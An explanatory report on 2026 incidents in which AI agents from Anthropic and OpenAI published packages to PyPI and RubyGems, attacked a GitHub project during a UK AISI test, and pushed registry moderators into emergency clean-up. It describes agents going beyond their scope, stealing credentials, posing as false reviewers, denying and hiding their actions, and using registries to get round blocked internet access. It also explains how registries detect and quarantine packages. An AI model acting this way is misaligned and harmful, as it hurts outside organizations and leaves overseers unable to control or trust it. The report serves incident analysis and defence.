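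Eighteen minutes is less than an hour, so Anthropic's corrected statement is consistent with the log. Anthropic has not explained how it arrived at the two earlier figures, though it may have timed a later step, such as the deletion of the project. The log is the better source because PyPI's system recorded the events as they happened. If the log is right, people could install the package from PyPI for at most about 18 minutes, because nobody can install a package from there once it is quarantined.

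Hakan's count of 19 pip downloads on that day also differs from Anthropic's figure of 15 systems, but they could both be right because one system can download a package more than once.

Accounts differ on who or what stopped the package. According to Anthropic, PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. In a story published in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard on 16 September, Hakan credits a man in Vienna with stopping it. Both can be true if the man's report set off an automatic quarantine. The advisory includes a report from an independent researcher, last modified at 11:47 UTC on 18 July, that lists all three versions. However, neither the advisory nor Hakan's newsletter establishes what triggered the quarantine, and an automatic scan could have detected the package at about the same time as a person did.

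### From the upload to the disclosure

Registry defenders dealt with the package within minutes, without knowing that it came from an Anthropic test. Anthropic did not know about the package at the time and found out only because a competitor had a similar problem.

- **18 July:** Claude publishes mlflow-ui, and PyPI quarantines it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face.
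- **23 July:** Anthropic starts to review its own test records and stops all cyber evaluations the same day.
- **24 July:** Anthropic identifies the PyPI incident and two others in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems.
- **27 July:** Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organizations.
- **30 July:** Anthropic publishes its account.

The notices therefore went out nine days after the upload. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic does not say whether the security vendor was one of the two. If the vendor did not know about the theft, its stolen credentials may have stayed valid for more than a week after PyPI dealt with the package.

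The July review relied on an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and these included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this incident in August while preparing records for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other case of similar severity.

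### A faulty test or a faulty judgement

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend.

Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic had told Claude to attack, given it false information about the internet and not listed the systems it was allowed to touch. If the connection had been closed, the same reasoning and plan would have harmed nobody. Anthropic also acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran and read the records more thoroughly.

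Outside commentators mostly read the July account the same way. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls it a containment story and points out that permission to attack one target does not limit where a model goes. Willison (2026) concluded that testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had become "a spectacularly risky business." Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the models seemed to have stuck to their assigned tests and not pursued goals of their own. Irregular called for more carefully controlled test environments and promised a white paper in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

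The open connection explains how Claude was able to publish the package, but not why it carried on for more than 1,300 actions after writing that a real upload would be wrong. Anthropic conceded part of this in its July post, writing that whatever Claude believed about its environment, the lengths it went to "fall short of ideal behavior." Claude also searched for money to pay for a phone number, which a sealed exercise would be unlikely to require.

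Anthropic then revised its position twice. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, after the experiments on the transcript, Anthropic described the two alignment problems as biased reasoning and recklessness, and called the PyPI case the most worrying. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

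The September assessment still found mitigating factors: Claude kept to its assigned exercise, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A choice Anthropic made during training may be part of the cause. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks meant to teach it about boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse in the company's alignment tests at the time. Anthropic now calls dropping the tasks a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's behavior, though it has not found a single root cause.

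Later simulations suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this. Anthropic gave several models an exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A program was trying to provoke the models, so these rates don't estimate how often they would do this in practice. Some models also reasoned, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, which makes their behavior harder to judge.

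The package reached PyPI because the connection was open and because Claude reasoned badly. It would have stayed off PyPI if the connection had been closed or if Claude had stopped at action 82, as it could have. The experiments give more weight to the model's judgement than Anthropic's first account did, because Claude had the evidence it needed and explained it away. They also count against the test's designers, since a clear statement of scope at the right moment usually stopped the model. Anthropic has since changed how it and its partners run such tests.

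Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the model. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for a review with access to transcripts and employees. The review was to run for eight weeks initially, with an option to extend it. No findings from METR appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### The British case

A second incident with Mythos 5 helps distinguish between the two explanations because the internet access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. It had switched off the developers' filters and connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools.

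AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the agent searching GitHub for keywords from its fictional scenario and finding a repository that it apparently mistook for part of the task. The agent then opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if a project maintainer accepts it.

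The agent created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and praise the change. It also emailed the maintainers under false names. When a user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. The agent came closest to success when a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

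AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The activity had begun on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its own incidents and five days before it disclosed them.

The two cases ended differently largely because a pull request needs a person's approval, which was withheld, while PyPI requires none. Even so, AISI warns that several of its cases only narrowly avoided a worse outcome, and that this depended on people paying attention.

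AISI's test had its own faults. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the permitted scope, and nobody had told it to stay away from outsiders. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. But AISI also saw such behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

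Mythos 5 behaved much the same way without a false statement about internet access, so such a statement cannot fully explain the PyPI upload. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports this conclusion. It repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that the people it was targeting were not real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the study found similar results in models from other companies.

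## OpenAI agents upload packages to RubyGems

Mythos 5 had instructions to attack something in both Irregular's exercise and the British test. The OpenAI agents that uploaded many packages to RubyGems in May 2026 were apparently just looking up information on public websites, mostly the meeting calendars and agendas of London councils. They used the packages to reach those pages and bring back the text.

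People outside OpenAI needed four months to work this out. It is still unclear when OpenAI itself knew.

### The uploads and the response

Kitts and colleagues reconstructed the case from the packages, which were public. They date the earliest to 5 May and the first with "oai" in its name, presumably short for OpenAI, to 8 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May.

Five of the package names end in ten-digit numbers that look like timestamps, counted in seconds since 1970. If so, an agent chose all five names within 33 seconds in the early hours of 12 May. Each also includes the name of a different program for tracking versions of code, as if the agent were trying one after another to see which would work.

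In a 12 May post that Willison reproduces, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team warned of "a major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages, "mostly targeting us, but some carrying exploits." RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts the same day. It described the traffic as a DDoS attack, which floods a service with more requests than it can handle.

Reporters disagreed about who Mensfeld meant by "us". Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* took the targets to be the registry's engineers and staff. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) named Mend.io, the security company where Mensfeld works. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that he meant RubyGems itself, which is the natural reading because he is on its security team.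 Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, described the incident more mildly as a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign" by newly created accounts.

On 13 May, RubyGems reported that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May.

But the agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. Kitts and colleagues list no response from RubyGems to either batch, and 83 packages are much easier to miss than 2,000.

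Kitts and colleagues published the explanation on 11 September. They belong to the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers who look for traces of AI agents on the web. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded to RubyGems. The group had already found agents posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Two days before the RubyGems report, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had found more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data. By then the researchers knew what these agents' work looked like, which nobody analyzing the packages in May could have known.

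### Fetching web pages through a registry

Someone who publishes malware usually wants downloads, so they give the package a name that people are likely to install by mistake or on purpose. The packages from May had names such as oaibx0092307, which nobody would type by accident, and many had few or no downloads.

The agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a separate documentation service that automatically processes every gem published to RubyGems. Aaron Patterson, a core contributor to Ruby, examined the code and confirmed this. Heaton (2026) points out in *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* that publishing a package was enough, without anyone installing it.

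The agents' scripts fetched pages from council websites, packed the text into a new gem and uploaded it to RubyGems. Anyone who knew the gem's name could then download it and read the pages. These gems needed no reader except an agent with a question to answer, whereas malware authors want strangers to download their packages. The agents also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, the automatic messages that a registry sends to other services when somebody publishes a package.

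The agents probably took this roundabout route to a council's calendar because they could not open the council's website themselves. OpenAI later said that they had used RubyGems "to access the internet", which suggests that they had little direct access to it. Companies often run agents in environments that block most of the web but allow access to package registries, because many programming tasks require them. An agent in such an environment can only get a web page through the services it can still reach.

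That is an inference, however, because Kitts and colleagues worked only from the packages and from conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They did not have the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and they say they do not know why the agents chose this method.

Besides fetching public pages, the agents tried to obtain other users' API keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, after someone else had found it. Ruby Central found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

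### Why Socket could not identify a purpose

Socket named the campaign GemStuffer. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), published on 13 May while registration was still closed, describes a set of gems containing web pages from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. The pages held meeting calendars, agendas and links to committees, and similar pages often list officials' contact details. Most of this information was already public.

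Edwards understood what the scripts did and saw that they were not a typical attack on developers, but the motive was unclear. Edwards suggested spam, an early version of a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself), an automated scraper using RubyGems as storage, or a deliberate test of how far someone could abuse a registry. Another suggestion was that the attacker wanted to show what they could do to government systems.

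The scraper explanation was close to the truth, but Edwards had no good reason to prefer it, because anyone who could upload a gem to RubyGems should also have been able to visit Lambeth's website. The explanation only makes sense if the uploader could reach a package registry but not the ordinary web, and few human attackers are in that position.

Two more details suggested a skilled person with a plan, though a group of agents with no such plan could also account for them. Edwards took the careful handling of unusual text characters as a sign of an experienced Ruby programmer, but language models also write competent Ruby. The scripts carried different API keys, which Edwards interpreted as insurance in case RubyGems revoked one. Agents working separately from separate accounts would also naturally have different keys.

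Edwards also assumed that somebody had planted the scripts on other people's machines by some other means, so the advice to companies was to search their systems for leftover files and find out how the scripts had got in. That was sensible advice against an ordinary intruder, but it now seems likely that the agents ran the scripts in their own environments and on RubyDoc.info. If so, most companies that followed the advice had nothing to find.

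The agents' own wording made it harder for an analyst to believe that they had a harmless purpose, such as researching council meetings. Some of their scripts had names such as "evil" and "hack". Willison quotes a comment in which an agent described its own code as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for documents from Southwark. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data without permission.

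The same comment specifies documents from January 2026, and the scripts that Edwards published also requested council calendars for that month. In hindsight, the limit to one month is a clue that someone had a specific question about a past meeting, because a data thief would have little reason to restrict a search of public meetings that way.

### 500 packages or more than 2,000

Published counts of the packages differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

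| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Packages that RubyGems had removed when Mensfeld gave an early update | Cybersecurity Help |
| 155 | Packages and versions that Socket linked to GemStuffer by 13 May | Edwards |
| More than 500 | Malicious packages that RubyGems reported removing by 13 May | Kitts and colleagues |
| More than 2,000 | Packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May | Kitts and colleagues |

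Socket's figure covers only the gems that Socket connected with the council pages, and it counts each version of a gem separately.

The gap between 500 and 2,000 is harder to explain, and neither Kitts and colleagues nor RubyGems has publicly done so. RubyGems' total rose from more than 120 to more than 500 during the clean-up, and it may have kept rising after 13 May. The two counts might also use different definitions, since a package can reach the registry without RubyGems' administrators classing it as malicious. Some of the 2,000 submissions may never have become available for download.

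SecurityWeek wrote in May that bot accounts had pushed more than 500 packages, but that was the number removed. Kitts and colleagues' figure of 2,000 is probably a better estimate of the attack's size because they compiled it months later, when they could examine the whole period. Heaton assigns all 2,000 packages to a single day, but the timeline by Kitts and colleagues spreads them over two days.

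### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

The most obvious evidence that the packages came from OpenAI is the names in their metadata. Hundreds of the packages have "oai" in their names, 15 give "oai" as their author, and one lists a Gmail address that begins with "openai". But a publisher can put anything in these fields. A person who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have used these names, and another company's model might have used them by mistake, since models trained on ChatGPT's output have sometimes identified themselves as OpenAI models.

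A search for "oai" also catches names by accident. One name on the researchers' list, fooaid503724d, may be "foo", a placeholder word in programming, followed by random characters. Accidents like this cannot explain hundreds of names, many of which begin with "oai". An attempt to frame OpenAI also seems unlikely, because whoever was behind it would presumably have drawn attention to the names. Edwards' analysis in May does not discuss them.

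Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and it rated them as 100% AI-generated. That estimate could be wrong, and human attackers also use language models to write code. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that the result supports the involvement of AI agents but does not connect those agents to OpenAI.

The similarities to DseWiki, a little-known German wiki, are stronger evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed that the agents there were its own. Those agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki as a bulletin board to ask each other for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

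Kitts and colleagues found that the agents that used RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). Two unrelated groups choosing from the whole web would not pick 49 of the same files by chance. But they might fetch the same files if both were working through the same list of questions, such as a public test that several companies use, so the overlap is not quite proof of a common owner.

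It also directly applies only to June, when the agents uploaded 83 packages. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the 49 files to the agents in general, which makes the link to the flood in May look stronger than it was. The agents in May fetched different files, which Kitts and colleagues describe as very similar in character to the wiki agents' files.

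For May, the researchers therefore relied more on how the agents worked. They found 1,397 packages that mention r.jina.ai, a public service that converts web pages into text that language models can easily read. The wiki agents had used it heavily. Many packages also mention example.com, a address reserved for examples, which the wiki agents had used to check whether they could post. Anyone can use either address, and example.com is so common in programmers' tests that it is weak evidence. The heavy use of r.jina.ai is better evidence because an ordinary package would rarely need it.

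The dates also fit, since Kitts and colleagues first saw the agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood of packages on RubyGems began.

Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. That seems right, because it is the only evidence that links the packages to agents whose owner was already known. The names also make it much less likely that another company's agents happened to be doing similar work in the same week. Even before OpenAI responded, there was a strong circumstantial case that its agents had made most of the packages, though the evidence could not establish who had made each one.

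### What OpenAI confirmed

In a statement that Muncaster quotes, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, and said that they did so to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information." It said it was still investigating, as part of a wider review of what its agents had done "during training and evaluation." That wording suggests that the agents were working for OpenAI and not for a customer.

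In the quoted statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the rest of the researchers' account, and it did not mention the code that ran on RubyDoc.info or the attempt to obtain other users' keys. OpenAI also did not say how many of the packages came from its agents or when it found out about them.

"Benign" is a fair description of the task if the agents were only supposed to look up council agendas, but it does not fit everything they did to complete it. Reading a public calendar does not require other people's keys, and RubyDoc.info had not offered its servers for this use. If the task was only to find information on the web, the packages were also side effects.

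Constantin reported that RubyGems says it cannot tell who wrote the packages. This is compatible with OpenAI's admission, because a registry can see which account uploaded a file and from which network address, but not which company's model wrote the file or who was running the model. OpenAI should have records it could use to determine this for each package, but its statement didn't include a list.

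### What the incident cost

For four days, nobody could open a RubyGems account. Existing users could still install and publish gems, and Haught said that the campaign had not compromised any existing packages. A developer without an account who finished a first gem on 12 May had to wait until the 16th to publish it, unless an existing user published it for them. RubyGems has not said how many people the freeze affected.

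When Mensfeld posted on 12 May, the maintainers had already been dealing with the packages for hours. RubyGems then kept registration closed while it worked on tighter limits for new accounts and a filter for hostile web traffic. It also slowed its webhooks, which can delay release notifications to services that depend on them. There is no public estimate of the hours or money involved.

Some of that work was necessary because the packages' purpose was unknown. Mensfeld worried publicly that the flood might be cover for something more sophisticated. A security team that suspects a decoy has to delete the spam and also check whether anyone has tampered with something else. The same uncertainty led Socket to investigate and to give its readers a list of things to look for on their own machines.

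The day after closing registration, RubyGems reported that the spam had stopped. Closing registration works against any flood from new accounts, whatever the cause, but it also shuts out honest newcomers. If a registry knows which company is running the agents, it can ask that company to stop them, which is much less disruptive.

### Four months without an explanation

RubyGems apparently did not have that option. Kitts and colleagues write that, as far as they understand from people in the RubyGems community, OpenAI never told the registry that it was responsible. This account is second-hand, but OpenAI did not dispute it in the statement that Muncaster quotes.

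Willison thinks that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. He considers both bad. OpenAI might instead have found the packages only shortly before the report came out and not yet contacted anyone. That would be less damning than choosing to stay silent, but the search would still have taken a long time, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

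OpenAI also compares poorly with the researchers, who identified its agents using public packages, many of them labeled "oai", while OpenAI had access to its own records. There were also signs of trouble inside the company. Kitts and colleagues date the first message that agents posted on OpenAI's own Artifactory server, a private store for software packages, to 12 May, the second day of the flood, and report that agents used RubyGems packages when they later attacked that server. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the connection at the time.

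Anthropic sent its notices nine days after Claude's upload to PyPI, but RubyGems waited 123 days after the flood of packages began for an explanation, which came from outside researchers. If OpenAI had traced the packages in May and restricted its agents, the agents would probably not have uploaded 83 more in June.

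## How registries detect and remove packages

In 2026, PyPI and RubyGems both removed packages that agents had published, without knowing that AI was involved. A process that registries built with human attackers in mind therefore determines how long strangers can install an agent's package.

### From upload to advisory

Once a new package is public on PyPI, volunteers and security companies scan it and report anything that looks harmful. If the reports are convincing, PyPI quarantines the project, and an administrator decides whether to restore or delete it. Finally, somebody writes a public advisory for people who may already have installed the package. RubyGems follows similar steps but does more of the scanning itself.

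| Step | PyPI | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Volunteers and outside companies, after publication | The registry's own systems and the security company Mend.io, after publication |
| Reporting | A button for any logged-in user, an API for selected researchers | Email to the security team, reports from scanners |
| Blocking | Automatic if trusted reporters flag the project, otherwise by an administrator | A member of the security team removes the gem |
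| Final decision | An administrator | The security team |
| Who pays | The Python Software Foundation and its donors; the volunteers work unpaid | Ruby Central; Mend.io employs a member of the security team |

PyPI still receives too many uploads to review before publication, Seth Larson explains in *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, a Talk Python podcast episode recorded in July. In 2025 the registry gained an average of about 360 new projects a day. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, put the number at more than 900 a day.

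PyPI began piloting its own upload scanner in 2020, and its administrators switched it off two years later. Accuracy is a serious obstacle to blocking packages automatically. When Chainguard, a security company, tested malware detectors on Python packages, the tools wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of the harmless ones. One harmless package set off 145,799 alerts, and stricter settings missed a lot of the malware. With 900 new projects a day, even a tool with a 15% error rate would block about 135 honest developers.

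The other obstacle is a shortage of staff. Mike Fiedler is still PyPI's only full-time safety and security engineer. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, supports both his post and Larson's. According to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap*, Fiedler told packaging developers in May 2026 that PyPI was receiving about 24,000 new packages a month, up from about 8,000, with no additional resources. The companies that scan PyPI have no commercial contract with it. They scan for their own customers or for publicity, and some report what they find to PyPI.

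### PyPI's quarantine

Since March 2024, any logged-in user has been able to report a PyPI project through a button on its page. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that the form asks for a reason and a link to the code that shows the problem. Selected researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can send reports from their own software. By August 2024, 498 reports had come through the button and 403 through the researchers' channel (PyPI, 2024).

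PyPI introduced quarantine in August 2024. Quarantine hides a project from the index that install tools read, but the owner and researchers can still see that the project is in quarantine. At first an administrator had to impose it, often at night or on a weekend and sometimes from a phone.

In the first few months, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects, released one and deleted the rest. The owner of the released project had disguised its code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and corrected this after an administrator got in touch. When administrators delete malware, they often also prohibit the name so that nobody can register it again.

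An established project can return from quarantine much sooner. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to publish two malicious versions of litellm. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined the package at about 13:38 UTC and released it at 15:27, after the two versions were deleted. In its original design, quarantine covers a whole project, so it also blocks downloads of older, clean versions.

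In December 2024, PyPI was considering automatically quarantining projects that drew enough credible reports. Under one proposal, automatic quarantine would require reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone would not trigger it, no matter how many there were. This rule would stop a group of strangers from taking down a competitor's project by reporting it, but a real warning from ordinary users would have to wait for an administrator.

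Automatic quarantine was working by spring 2026. It stopped a malicious release of telnyx, another established Python package, after trusted reporters flagged it, according to PyPI's incident report on litellm and telnyx (2026). Fiedler says in the podcast that PyPI lets reports from volunteers with very few false accusations trigger an automatic quarantine. A person then reviews the case and either restores or removes the project. These accounts do not include the number of trusted reports now required.

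This helps reconcile the two accounts of how mlflow-ui was stopped. Anthropic credited PyPI's automatic systems, while Hakan credited a man in Vienna. Twelve days before Claude's upload, Fiedler had singled out a volunteer in Austria, Kamil Mankowski, whose software often reports malware within 30 minutes of publication. The first analysis of mlflow-ui in OSV's advisory comes from a contributor called kam193. That username could fit Mankowski, but the advisory gives no full name.

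PyPI most likely responded to mlflow-ui so quickly because a volunteer's software flagged the package and PyPI's software acted on the report. The quarantine may not have required a decision by anyone at PyPI, so it is fair to call it automatic, but it still depended on someone outside PyPI who had built a scanner and earned the administrators' trust.

### How quickly PyPI acts

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days, according to PyPI (2025). At least 160 reports took more than a day.

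These percentages describe PyPI's response to reports, not how long malware was available. A package that sits on PyPI for a month before anyone reports it still counts as a fast case if an administrator removes it within an hour of the report. Some reports are also wrong, and several can concern the same package.

A package's exposure window runs from its publication until people can no longer install it from the registry. PyPI has published the full window for litellm and telnyx.

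| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure window | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

In both cases, about half the window had passed before anyone reported the package to PyPI. Both packages had many users who might notice a problem, so an obscure package could easily go unreported for longer.

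Snyk gives a slightly longer window for litellm, about three hours. PyPI's figure is preferable because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records.

PyPI took longer after the first report to quarantine telnyx automatically than it took to quarantine litellm, and it does not explain the difference. The first report on telnyx may not have carried enough weight, so that the system had to wait for a trusted reporter. litellm drew 13 user reports and a busy public discussion, which an administrator would have found hard to overlook. Automatic quarantine saves time only once a trusted reporter, or that reporter's software, has reported the package.

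Automatic quarantine could save a good deal of time by blocking installs of a package while it waits for an administrator. In the year to August 2024, PyPI resolved more than 90% of issues within 24 hours, and over 95% of those took an administrator less than a minute, so most of the delay was waiting for an administrator to become available.

Older figures suggest that PyPI has kept up with its growth but has not become much faster at handling reports. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) found that PyPI completed most responses within about eight hours of a report, excluding seven cases that took more than two weeks. PyPI resolved more than 90% of reports within a day in 2024 and 92% in 2025.

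Larson counted more than 2,800 malware reports between the PyCon US conferences of 2025 and 2026. That period overlaps with 2025, so this count cannot be added to the 2025 total of more than 2,000. The number of reports seems to have grown more slowly than the number of new projects, which more than doubled. A smaller share of new projects may be malicious, or reporters may be missing more of them, but the totals don't show which.

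### RubyGems, npm and container registries

RubyGems has not published comparable response times. In its 2025 statement, it wrote that it had detected a set of malicious gems on 20 July and begun removing them immediately. That response time starts at detection and excludes how long the gems had already been available.

RubyGems' claim that its systems detect 70–80% of the gems it removes also depends on what it counts as its systems. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, which Mend.io published during the May 2026 flood, says that Mend.io's scanner produces most of the malware reports RubyGems receives. Both claims can be true if RubyGems counts that scanner among its systems, or if it finds most malware itself and gets most of its outside reports from Mend.io.

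Mend.io's account also shows how closely the company works with the registry. Its scanner flagged the first 120 or so packages on 11 May, partly because many of them contacted British government websites. Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is on the RubyGems security team, confirmed that they were malicious and removed them. He then found a flaw that let the uploader create accounts in bulk, but uploads increased before RubyGems could install his fix.

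This arrangement gives a non-profit registry expert help that it might not otherwise be able to afford. It also means that much of what the public knows about RubyGems' defences comes from a company that sells such scanning. Mend.io wrote of "tens of thousands" of packages, far more than the roughly 2,000 that Kitts and colleagues attributed to agents or the 500 that RubyGems reported removing. Mensfeld had inside access to the registry, so the higher number may include empty gems or rejected uploads that outsiders could not see. Mend.io doesn't explain how it counted, and the number of packages remains uncertain.

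Outside companies count the malware on npm, but their counts don't measure how quickly the registry removes it. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, about 90% of them on npm. ReversingLabs' count for PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. Because these are one company's findings, the fall could mean that there was less malware or that the company's tools detected a smaller share of it. GitHub owns npm and pays for its administration, but outside companies such as Socket and Sonatype published much of the analysis of the August 2026 flood on npm.

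The PyPI and RubyGems incidents provide no evidence of how quickly Docker Hub or GitHub's container registry would find and remove an agent's image, because the agents in those incidents published packages, not images. PyPI's response times are no guide either. Companies run both container registries, and a scanner that looks for suspicious behavior during installation would have nothing to observe, since a container image runs no code until someone starts it.

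### Exposure windows and advisories

The public cases put the agents' packages next to two that human attackers published through hijacked projects.

| Package | Published | First detection or report | Blocked or removed | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| litellm, two versions | 24 March 2026, by human attackers | 1 h 19 min after upload | Quarantined after 2 h 32 min | PYSEC-2026-2 |
| telnyx | Late March 2026, by human attackers | 1 h 45 min after upload | Quarantined after 3 h 42 min | PYSEC-2026-3 |
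| RubyGems flood | 11–12 May 2026, by OpenAI agents | First 120 or so flagged on 11 May | More than 500 removed by 13 May; no times for individual gems | One gem with an "oai" name: 7 July |
| mlflow-ui | 18 July 2026, by Claude | About 16 min after the project appeared | Quarantined within 18 min | In the shared database after 55 min |

mlflow-ui has by far the shortest window, but it does not follow that registries catch agents' packages faster than other malware. The package was new, had no honest users and collected secrets as soon as someone installed it, which is the kind of behavior that scanners look for. The attackers behind litellm hid their code in a package that people already trusted.

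An advisory is for people who installed a package before the registry blocked it. Companies run tools that check the software on their machines against lists of known problems, and these tools cannot flag a package until it is listed.

Malicious packages fit badly into CVE, the main system for security warnings, in which each numbered public record describes a flaw in a piece of software. Larson points out in the podcast that malware is itself the threat rather than flawed software, and that a CVE for every malicious package could create millions of records. A separate public database therefore collects reports of malicious packages from volunteers and companies, and OSV republishes its entries.

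The volunteer's analysis of mlflow-ui reached the database at 12:22 UTC on the day of the upload, about 37 minutes after the quarantine. Amazon's security service added an analysis of two of the three versions ten days later. People who had installed the package got a warning on the first day, but the statement that an Anthropic agent had made it was not added to the entry until 9 September, 53 days after the upload.

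The RubyGems entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) for a gem called oaicx2721076, was much slower and less useful. ReversingLabs dated its finding 7 July, and the database imported it two days later. The entry does not describe what the gem does, so a reader cannot tell whether to change any passwords or only delete the gem.

The advisory also gives no upload date. If the gem was uploaded in the flood of 11 and 12 May, the advisory came about eight weeks later. If it was one of the 83 packages that agents uploaded on 18 June, the delay was 19 days. Few people are likely to have installed a gem with such a name, so the delay probably did little harm. The same delay would be serious for a package that steals credentials, because a thief can use a stolen password long before the owner's tools flag the package as malicious.

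### What detection misses

Quarantine figures are better evidence about false alarms than about missed malware. Only one of the first 140 quarantined projects was restored, and Fiedler says Mankowski's reports included no false positives. But a reporter can achieve such a record by flagging only the clearest cases, and nobody can count the malicious packages that remain undetected.

Detection sometimes depends partly on luck. According to Snyk, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malicious litellm release because his computer ran out of memory. A bug made the malware start itself repeatedly, and without that bug it might have gone unnoticed for longer. The attackers then tried to hide the public warning on GitHub by posting 88 comments from hijacked accounts in 102 seconds, and closed the discussion from a maintainer's account. Reports made through PyPI's own button go to PyPI's administrators,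 so nobody can close them from a maintainer's account.

A package may also contain very little harmful code when a scanner examines it. PyPI describes an earlier package, yocolor, that helped deliver malware from a separate website. Whoever controls such a website can change what it delivers without changing the package. A scanner that reads only the files on PyPI can detect the request for more code but not the code a victim will receive.

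If a scanner unpacks an archive differently from an install tool such as pip, it may examine harmless code while the tool installs something else. In 2026, PyPI added checks that reject some irregular files, as part of a wider effort to make different programs read packages the same way.

Other packages contain no attack on the user, so a malware scanner has nothing to detect. Many gems in the May flood, for example, held only a council's meeting agenda. The May packages stood out because of their volume and the scripts that some of them carried, but the June batch was much smaller and apparently drew no response.

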